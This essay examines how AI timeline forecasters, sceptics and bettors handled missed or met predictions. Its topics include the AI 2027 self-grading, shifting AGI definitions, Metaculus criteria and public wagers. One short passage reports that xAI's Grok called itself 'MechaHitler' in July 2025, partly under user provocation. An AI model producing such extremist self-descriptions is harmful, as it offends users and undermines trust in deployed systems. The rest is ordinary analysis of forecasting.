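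One verdict depends on whether a mistake in a graph is corrected. In April 2025 the team published a curve for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, drawn with a simplified formula that didn't match the forecasting model it was supposed to illustrate. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown by the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model in which AI develops as fast as in the scenario.

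It seems fair to hold the authors to 0.66, because readers saw only the curve. The model is better evidence of what the authors believed, but they chose which run to compare after the fact. Reporting only the 1.04 would have changed the standard after the prediction missed, but they gave both numbers so that readers could decide.

The AI Futures Project judged most of its predictions without numbers to be on pace, and the lack of numbers gave it more room for judgment in grading its own work. It had predicted in the scenario that AI systems in real use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The project listed this as a possible counterexample but left the verdict open, because a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke, and users had provoked some of Grok's.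 The footnote was in the original publication, so the exception is legitimate, though a stricter judge might still have marked the prediction wrong. One reader also complained that the project had not specified how often companies would have to update their models to be doing so "frequently", which made that prediction easy to mark as correct.

A score like this can turn a missed prediction into a new date, moved by an amount that readers can check. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

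In July they added a note to the post saying that newer data put the pace at about 75%. Without the adjustment, that pace would mean August 2027 to the end of 2028.

### Back to 2027

During 2026 the team moved its dates earlier three times. It was forecasting several milestones, including AGI in its own strict sense, though headline writers often treated all the dates as forecasts of "AGI". An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a similar standard for all of AI research, including deciding what to try next.

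| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the change. METR had improved its set of tasks, three new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

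That last reason deserves more suspicion than the others, because Kokotajlo changed the requirement after seeing a result, and the change moved his forecast back toward his earlier view. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the shift probably came from the trend. He also disclosed that he had lowered the requirement, so anyone who disagrees can add the six months back.

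The August forecast relied less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The second method assumes that the speed multiple minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

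The date depends heavily on how much AI was already speeding up programmers. If it made them only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range METR had measured earlier in the year, the same calculation gives May 2029. If it made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's employees had reported in a survey, the calculation gives September 2027. Each estimate has a respectable source, so someone determined to keep an old date could choose whichever one supported it. The team made this harder by publishing its own estimates and letting readers enter theirs.

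The same update raised the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%. It also clarified that the forecasts assumed AI companies would go as fast as technically possible. This condition is sensible, but it gives the forecaster a new way to explain a miss. If there is no Automated Coder by 2028, someone will have to decide whether the companies held back. The team hasn't said who would decide, and it is campaigning for the companies to slow down.

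METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. METR combined results from many tests into one score and found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. It estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

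Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR had estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, and crediting 80% of the increase to AI gives roughly 1.7. The 80% was only METR's guess, and the public version of the report left out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration. METR also said it would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast, in which case the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of 1.24.

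Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 at under 4%. The model simulates futures with different settings, and the team kept only those that matched METR's finding. Half of these reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. But a result with such a low predicted probability is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the simulations that matched it may be the most unusual ones. The team considered several explanations for the model's failure but couldn't settle on one.

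They had other reasons to move the date. Several simpler projections put the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, although one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the group, had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. In November the whole group moved the milestone to 2027 and gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

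People outside the team changed their views in the same direction. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that, taken at face value, the report showed AI speeding up research much more than he had expected. Mowshowitz reported that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. But they were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement doesn't confirm METR's estimate.

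The team's new title announced that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". In the scenario, AI became superintelligent by the end of that year, which is a stronger claim than a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving during it. If 2027 does turn out to be the year, the authors should get credit for each probability they gave, including the roughly 20% chance of AGI by then that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026, and not the credit due to someone who had been sure of 2027 throughout. Otherwise, anyone who changed dates often enough could get full credit by pointing to the one that came true.

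### Musk's later date

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He later moved the date to 2027 without explaining how events had differed from what he expected.

A careful forecaster could have moved the date to the same year, so the size of the change is not the problem. In April 2024, his date was about 20 months away. If he meant it as a median and thought AI had the same chance each month of reaching the predicted level, then at the end of 2025 his new median would have been another 20 months away, in August 2027.

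Musk gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether the end of 2025 was his median, his most likely date or just a hopeful guess. We also can't tell from his new date whether he learned anything from missing the old one. Kokotajlo's dates moved further during 2025, but we can learn more from them because he said what had changed his mind and we can check whether it was true.

### Ed Zitron's bubble

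Some AI skeptics have the opposite habit: they predict that progress will soon stop or that the industry will soon collapse, and repeat the prediction when it fails. The best-documented case is Ed Zitron, who runs a small public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers.

In March 2024, Zitron asked whether AI had peaked. That summer he wrote that generative AI was peaking, "if it hasn't already peaked", and could do little more than it already did. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) found six more occasions over the next two years when he said the bubble was about to burst.

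Zitron (2025) set out his expectations in most detail in August 2025, in *AI Bubble 2027*. He mocked *AI 2027* for hiding behind invented company names and failing to commit to a prediction. He said he would not write "a strict timeline" either, but he cited a venture capitalist who thought the industry could run out of money in six quarters. Zitron took this to mean that things would have truly collapsed around February 2027.

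In the article, Zitron usefully defined the bubble bursting as big technology companies pulling back, investment drying up, and AI companies failing because they couldn't raise money, sell themselves or go public. He also listed events to watch for, including slower growth at the chipmaker Nvidia and the collapse of either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Several items on the list would support his case whatever happened. He wrote that it would be nearly impossible for OpenAI or Anthropic to go public, and that if one did, the listing would expose the company's "rotten economics". He thought it would be bad for OpenAI if its giant data centre in Texas failed to get going, and also bad if it succeeded, because OpenAI might not be able to pay for it. Each of these claims could be true, but if both outcomes count in favour of a collapse, neither helps us much in judging whether one is coming.

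The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's record in 2026 in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu wrote that he had no strong position on AI progress and owned AI shares only through ordinary index funds and a few early investments. He started with a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft also kept growing by more than 10% a year.

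*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes some of Luu's other findings. Zitron expected the coding company Cursor to sell at a fire-sale price and thought $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion. When asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". Luu found that most of Zitron's later predictions either had dates still in the future or were too vague to check.

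The arithmetic that might excuse Musk doesn't excuse Zitron, because "no later than" leaves almost no probability for later dates. If Zitron was 95% sure that the bubble would pop by the end of June 2026, then once June had passed, his new median should have been the date by which he had previously been 97.5% sure it would pop. That date is in the far tail of his old forecast, which he had hardly expected to need. A miss like this should make him doubt the theory behind the date. If he had a good reason to keep the theory, such as a new source of investment he hadn't known about, he needed to say so and estimate how much longer the bubble would last.

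Instead, according to The Argument, his conclusion stayed the same while his reasons changed. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses weren't using AI and that it wasn't making them money. By spring 2026 OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month, and he put more weight on the possibility that AI companies were faking their numbers. He admitted that he had no proof for one of his main suspicions about OpenAI. Fraud does happen, but here it was a new explanation for why his old one had failed, and he should have treated it as a separate claim that needed its own evidence.

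Zitron also said repeatedly that AI was not improving. In December 2024 he said its products had been stuck for over a year, and in January 2026 he wrote that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu pointed out that together, these statements imply that AI made no progress between December 2023 and January 2026. Zitron acknowledged limited improvement in mid-2026.

A financial crash would not prove him right about the technology. The dot-com crash wiped out many internet companies, but the internet still became as important as its supporters had hoped. According to The Argument, there is a serious case for worrying about AI companies' finances, because competition forces them to replace models before earning back their training costs. Someone could accept that case and still expect AGI within a few years.

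Zitron (2026) returned to the subject in *Premium* on 20 November, complaining that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point, since a warning can be useful even if the crash comes later than expected, especially to people who would have lost their savings. But someone who says "no later than" has ruled out being early. His other date, February 2027, is less than three months away.

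## Changing what the milestone means

People can still defend a prediction after its date has passed if its key term changes meaning. "AGI by 2027" is easy to fulfil if AGI means a system that can talk about anything, and hard if it means a system that could win a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 made the problem public. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether he was right, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

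### What would settle each definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing a system against that definition would require listing the work people do for pay, weighting it by value, and comparing the system with people on a fair sample. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. A system that outperformed people at every one of those jobs but couldn't do physical work would still fall just short of "most", so anyone who says it meets the definition has narrowed "work" to office work.

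*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of the people trying to build it. It mentions a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is more specific, but a company can earn that much without AGI, as Google's parent company did in 2024, mostly from advertising. It also leaves room to dispute whether a system "could generate" the profit. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they didn't specify a test for the panel to use.

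The same month, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of colleagues, including Gary Marcus, proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the theory behind many IQ tests, such as mathematics, working memory and hearing, and made each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A score of 100% would settle whether a system is an AGI, but 90% would not, because the missing tenth matters much more if it is memory than if it is hearing.

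Other definitions refer to jobs. The older proposals that the AGI Society lists include an employment test from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who suggested counting the share of ordinary human jobs that a machine could do acceptably. A more recent version sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge work. Employers could test whether an AI system meets it by giving the system the same probation period as a new employee in a representative set of jobs. Employment figures couldn't show whether the threshold had been met, because a company may keep workers whom AI could replace, or dismiss workers because it wrongly expects AI to replace them.

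Anthropic preferred the term "powerful AI", and in March 2025 it told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research treated this as a forecast of AGI. According to the passage quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work through complex tasks for days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. The forecast is now due. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the forecast in mathematics, one of the four fields Anthropic named, but Anthropic didn't specify who would judge the rest.

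### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to avoid such arguments by writing the tests down. Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. Its URL still contains an older title, about the first "artificial general intelligence system", so somebody presumably added "weakly" later. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system must meet four requirements that a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

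| Requirement | Progress |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human | In 2025, judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Score 90% on Winograd sentences, which use ambiguous pronouns to test common sense | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one version in 2023, and later models have very probably passed |
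| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | GPT-4 scored 700, when 600 had been enough in 2016, but outsiders can't check the training data |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | No demonstration has yet settled the question |

The system must also be "unified", for example by explaining its reasoning on the exam or reporting its progress in the game, so developers can't wire four specialized programs together and claim the milestone. The same rule would help in the argument about Astra. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared within days of the AGI claims, but as the AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model had found it. Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

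In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested that AI had met every requirement except the Atari game, and pointed out that forecasters still expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarizes the exchange. An earlier blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, went further and described the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed a range of language abilities and a DeepMind program called Agent57 mastered Atari games. But those were two separate systems, and Agent57 learned from billions of frames of play, whereas the 100 hours the question allows is about 22 million frames. Calling the question resolved in spirit means dropping its hardest requirement and its rule against combining systems.

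Other forecasters complained that the criteria were too easy. After Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, one forum reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. The reply was that the question had only ever been about its own criteria, not weak AGI. Metaculus also has a stronger question about "general AI", and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that even this one would resolve on a system the market's author wouldn't feel comfortable calling AGI. The author worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still pass. The market was tiny and used play money, but its author raised the objection before any system had qualified, so it can't be an excuse for a surprising result.

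The forecast date has moved a good deal, although the criteria have not changed. When someone opened the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader in that market bet no, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. Shortly after that date passed, the median on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. In June 2026 it was 23 June 2028, and a reading from the second half of that year was 3 September 2027. The question was still open then and doesn't seem to have resolved since.

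We can learn little from these dates about when AI will be as capable as a college graduate, because they depend heavily on whether a company bothers to have its best model learn a game from 1984 under the stated conditions. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people on most levels, so it might well learn this one too. Under the rules, a "confident credible statement" from the developer would be enough, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts would vote. They might then be unable to settle the SAT requirement, since a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten old exams. Read strictly, the question may never resolve in favour of any ordinary language model, even one far more capable than its author had in mind.

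### Lowering the bar and raising it

Some people have said since 2023 that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that year that language models qualified because they could do tasks they hadn't been directly trained to do. Musser distinguishes generality from skill in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matched a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task.

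A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers allows for this view by grading breadth and performance separately. It classes ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", at least equal to an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and "expert AGI" the top tenth. People may therefore agree completely about what the models can do but disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023. But a forecaster who predicted that AGI would transform the economy by 2025, and then counts GPT-4 as fulfilling that prediction, has moved the goalposts.

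Huang's claims are harder to defend. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September he credited Astra with bringing AGI, which it couldn't have done if AGI had already arrived by March. TechSpot noted that this was his second declaration of the year, on different grounds from the first, and that both sounded like attempts to sell chips. OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term "AGI", according to The Next Web (2026).

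In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman's remark comes close to fulfilling that prediction, though he gave it as a personal opinion. Roose's forecast is much easier to check than a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because we only need to know what a company said.

The consultancy Forrester also says AGI is here, and that independent observers keep pushing the definition toward superintelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites criteria that Forrester's analysts published in August 2025, before Astra existed. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but the analysts applied them generously. They had named three capabilities and wrote that Astra was barely over the threshold for two. At the stage of AGI they say Astra has reached, a system can work on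 related tasks for days, notice gaps in its knowledge and refine its own actions, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is far from the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's definition. The analysts also wrote that AGI came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although their own range had been 2026 to 2030.

Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to develop the well-educated-adult definition and then switching to a harder list of ten tasks. But Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published the list at the end of 2024, ten months before the definition came out. A better objection is that when Marcus used the list to answer Huang, he treated a test that would be enough to show generality as one every AGI must pass. When they published the list, Marcus reported that he and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the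 ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but a system that completes fewer could still be general. Marcus could instead have answered Huang with Astra's score on the definition he signed in 2025.

Marcus makes the opposite accusation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that recent claims of success depend on redefining what AGI has historically meant. Some of the people who popularized the term agree with him about the current systems. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and still lacked a creative spark. Yet Goertzel also called the human level "an arbitrary point". The early researchers expected machines to pass through it on the way to something greater, so the history doesn't support requiring AGI to be superhuman.

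People with short timelines have also made their definitions stricter. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group requires AGI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and forecasts separate milestones such as the Automated Coder. The strict definition makes their own forecast harder to fulfil. It makes it easier for a sceptic to defend the claim that AGI has not arrived yet, so whether the definition came before the result matters more when a sceptic adopts it.

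Company leaders could also stop using the term AGI. In August 2025, days after the release of GPT-5, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", though in January he had been confident that OpenAI knew how to build it. His criticism was reasonable, and Toner, a former OpenAI board member with no forecast date of her own to defend, had written in April that the term confused more than it clarified. But OpenAI had used it in its charter and contracts for years. To his credit, Altman offered a more specific target in October, a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had objected to the term earlier, in October 2024, and proposed a substitute that was at least as demanding and had a date.

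### From "it can't" to "it will spread slowly"

As AI passed more tests, people who expected long timelines based their arguments less on what it couldn't do and more on how slowly people would adopt it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. They expect the last to take decades, as it did with electricity.

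Williams calls his own version "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly and rejects confident predictions that deep learning is about to stall. But he doubts that AI will soon do most AI research, become superintelligent and transform society almost at once, partly because changes on this scale are very rare. He concedes that none of the arguments is decisive.

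A sceptic can honestly adopt this position, but probably with less confidence than before. Suppose that in 2023 someone was 80% sure that AI would not transform the economy by 2035. They gave a 60% chance that AI would be unable to do the work, a 20% chance that it would be able to but would spread too slowly, and a 20% chance of transformation. If they now accept that AI can do the work, only the last two outcomes remain, and they are equally likely, so the forecast should fall from 80% to 50%. They can stay at 80% only if they already thought in 2023 that capable AI was four times as likely to spread too slowly as to transform the economy.

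Some people held that view early. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric power stations opened in the 1880s but did little for factory productivity until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Williams links to work by fellow sceptics, including a piece the economist Robin Hanson published in April 2023, a month after GPT-4, and Tyler Cowen's explanation in February 2025 of why he expected a slow take-off. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came three months before the Olympiad gold medal and well over a year before the Riemann proof. None of them invented the argument to explain away those results. But someone who wrote in 2023 that language models would never reason, and first argued in 2026 that adoption would be slow, has changed their view and should say so.

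The claim that adoption is slow can also be checked, and the evidence so far is mixed. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), observed that models were becoming more impressive at the pace short-timeline forecasters expected, but more useful at the pace long-timeline forecasters expected. Wiblin also reports that a group of fairly bullish forecasters had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in 2025. It reached $30 billion. Customers were therefore paying for AI much sooner than even these forecasters had predicted, although a company can spend a lot on AI without changing much about how it works.

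Financial markets were indifferent when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). This suggests that investors no longer took "AGI" to mean an event that would change the economy overnight, the prospect that had made forecasts of AGI interesting. The market reaction is little evidence of what Astra can do.

Slow adoption in places like hospitals and law firms may not delay AI research much, because AI can speed up research if just a few companies adopt it, and those companies are eager to. A sceptic needs a reason to think AI would be held up there too. Wiblin gives two reasons that attracted more attention in late 2025. The first is that most of the work at an AI company isn't software engineering, so free and instant coding might speed up research only modestly. The second is that improvements get harder to find,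 so a lot of help from AI might be needed just to keep up the old pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed is evidence against the second reason, at least for now.

### How "long timelines" became shorter

The term "long timelines" has also changed meaning. On 1 April 2025, Toner recalled that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come "perhaps as soon as within 10 or 20 years", while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come "any time in the next 30 years". Forethought's example of long timelines was Ege Erdil's median of 2045, which was "20 years away" and would have counted as short a few years earlier. By January 2026, Wiblin was applying the term to people who expected AI to match human workers in about ten years, and he told listeners that ten years "isn't comfortable either".

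Marcus's reasoning in early 2023 implied that AGI was about 70 years away. By 2025 he was among those who thought it was about ten years away, and people still described him as having long timelines. The passing of time explains only a few years of that change. The rest is a concession by the sceptics, which is easy to miss because the label stayed the same. Short-timeline forecasters can make the opposite mistake if they take a ten-year estimate as agreement with them, because predicting AGI in 2027 was still very different from predicting it in 2035.

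Not everyone's timelines shrank. In the discussion under *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, one reader objected that long timelines had become short only among the people in technology whom Toner knew. Two months earlier, a room full of computational physicists had laughed when somebody asked whether AI might soon replace them, and one had answered, "not in our lifetimes".

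## What happened when the terms were written down as wagers

People who bet on a prediction have to agree beforehand on what its words mean and who will decide the result. Between April 2022 and March 2025, people who disagreed about AI progress made five well-known bets, and most were soon followed by results that their wording didn't cover.

The odds in a bet also show how confident each side needed to be. Someone who risks $3 to win $1 must be right more than 75% of the time to make money on average, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. At even odds, the figure is 50%.

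### Scott Alexander's five pictures

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, could draw a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid, but it couldn't reliably put them where the user asked. Researchers use the term compositionality for the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected a few months of research to fix the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence, and offered to bet.

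They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. On 1 June 2025, they would run each prompt ten times on the best image model they could access. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

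These terms set a strict standard for each picture but required little reliability. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of drawing any given scene correctly on each independent attempt. It would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts at a prompt. Alexander needed this to happen for at least three of the five prompts, so he would have had a 77% chance of winning.

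That September, Scott Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. He gave Google's Imagen three successes: the cat, llama and basketball scenes. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the change had made the prompt harder. He was stricter with Parti, another Google model, and did not count a scene that it drew correctly on its eleventh attempt.

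Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to judge the pictures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with newer models. One prompt asked for "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", which left unclear whether the man or the cat should wear the hat. Chen explains in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that nine of the ten pictures passed after the judges agreed it should be the cat. DALL-E 3 also passed the farmer prompt, which left it one prompt short of winning. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s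 bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%. The terms were public, so the forecasters were wrong about either the models or how strictly Chen would judge them.

By December 2024 Google's Imagen 3 could satisfy most of the bet's five prompts, though people disagreed on how many. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a reader's post, gave it four out of five after only four pictures per prompt. Alexander gave pictures from the same model three, partly because the fox had no lipstick. Either score would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he left the bet open.

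On the agreed day, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were partly succeeding by coincidence. Because the bet required correct details and an outside judge, he had been unable to collect on a result he came to consider too weak.

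Both sides agreed that Alexander had won under the terms, but they disagreed about what the result meant. Surge AI had presented the bet as part of a larger disagreement about whether more data and computing would fix errors in image composition or AI needed a fundamentally different approach. Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which is much broader than drawing three scenes out of five. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but rejected the broader claim. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. 4o also failed four times in a row to draw a line of characters that included a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels.

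This didn't move the goalposts, since Marcus had told Alexander in June 2022 that the general problem mattered, not the particular prompts. Alexander also reported that 4o still couldn't follow a longer prompt of his own, with a fox, a raven, a key and a newspaper. But Vitor had thought the problem was AI-complete, and nobody took 4o's five pictures to mean that a general intelligence had arrived. Like chess, the task turned out to require less intelligence than its doubters had believed. If Gwern had written five new prompts of the same difficulty on the day of the test, training on the old ones could not have explained the result.

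Marcus offered a new bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in under an hour, but he would need to define "easy" with a number before the bet could be settled.

### Seven thresholds against short timelines

Two months before Alexander's bet, a post on the forum LessWrong had put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven thresholds they listed. The deadline would be either the start of 2026, at even odds, or the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour.

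Matthew Barnett later went back through the list and was shocked by how badly he had chosen.

| Threshold | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A single training run with 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there easily |
| Over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight |
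| Over 80% on hard programming problems from the APPS benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

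The "no more than one" rule made betting against AI riskier than it appears from the list. If the seven thresholds were independent, a 23% chance of reaching each would give AI an even chance of reaching at least two. They weren't independent, since progress on one benchmark usually comes with progress on others, so the true break-even figure was higher. Still, someone who thought each threshold unlikely to be reached could be more likely to lose the bet than win it.

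Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on 2030, which made sense only if he was more than 75% sure he would win. Critics pointed out that the original post had claimed a probability of just over 30%, so its author could decline both bets without contradiction. Barnett answered that the thresholds fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should have given the thresholds a much higher chance. Other critics said money would be worth little to the winners if AI turned out to be catastrophic.

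Within months, a new model did far better on MATH than expected. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many were simple exercises. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. He concluded that the test was surprisingly easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He cut his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

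He discounted a test after seeing the result, as many people did in those years. But he had bet on the test, so his prediction would still be judged by it, whatever he now thought of it. He said at the time that he would pay if he lost.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, although AI had not yet clearly reached two of the thresholds. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He wrote that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but kept the right to return it if AI progress was unexpectedly slow. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he had made the mistake because his timelines were too long and he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. Besiroglu conceded in December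 2023.

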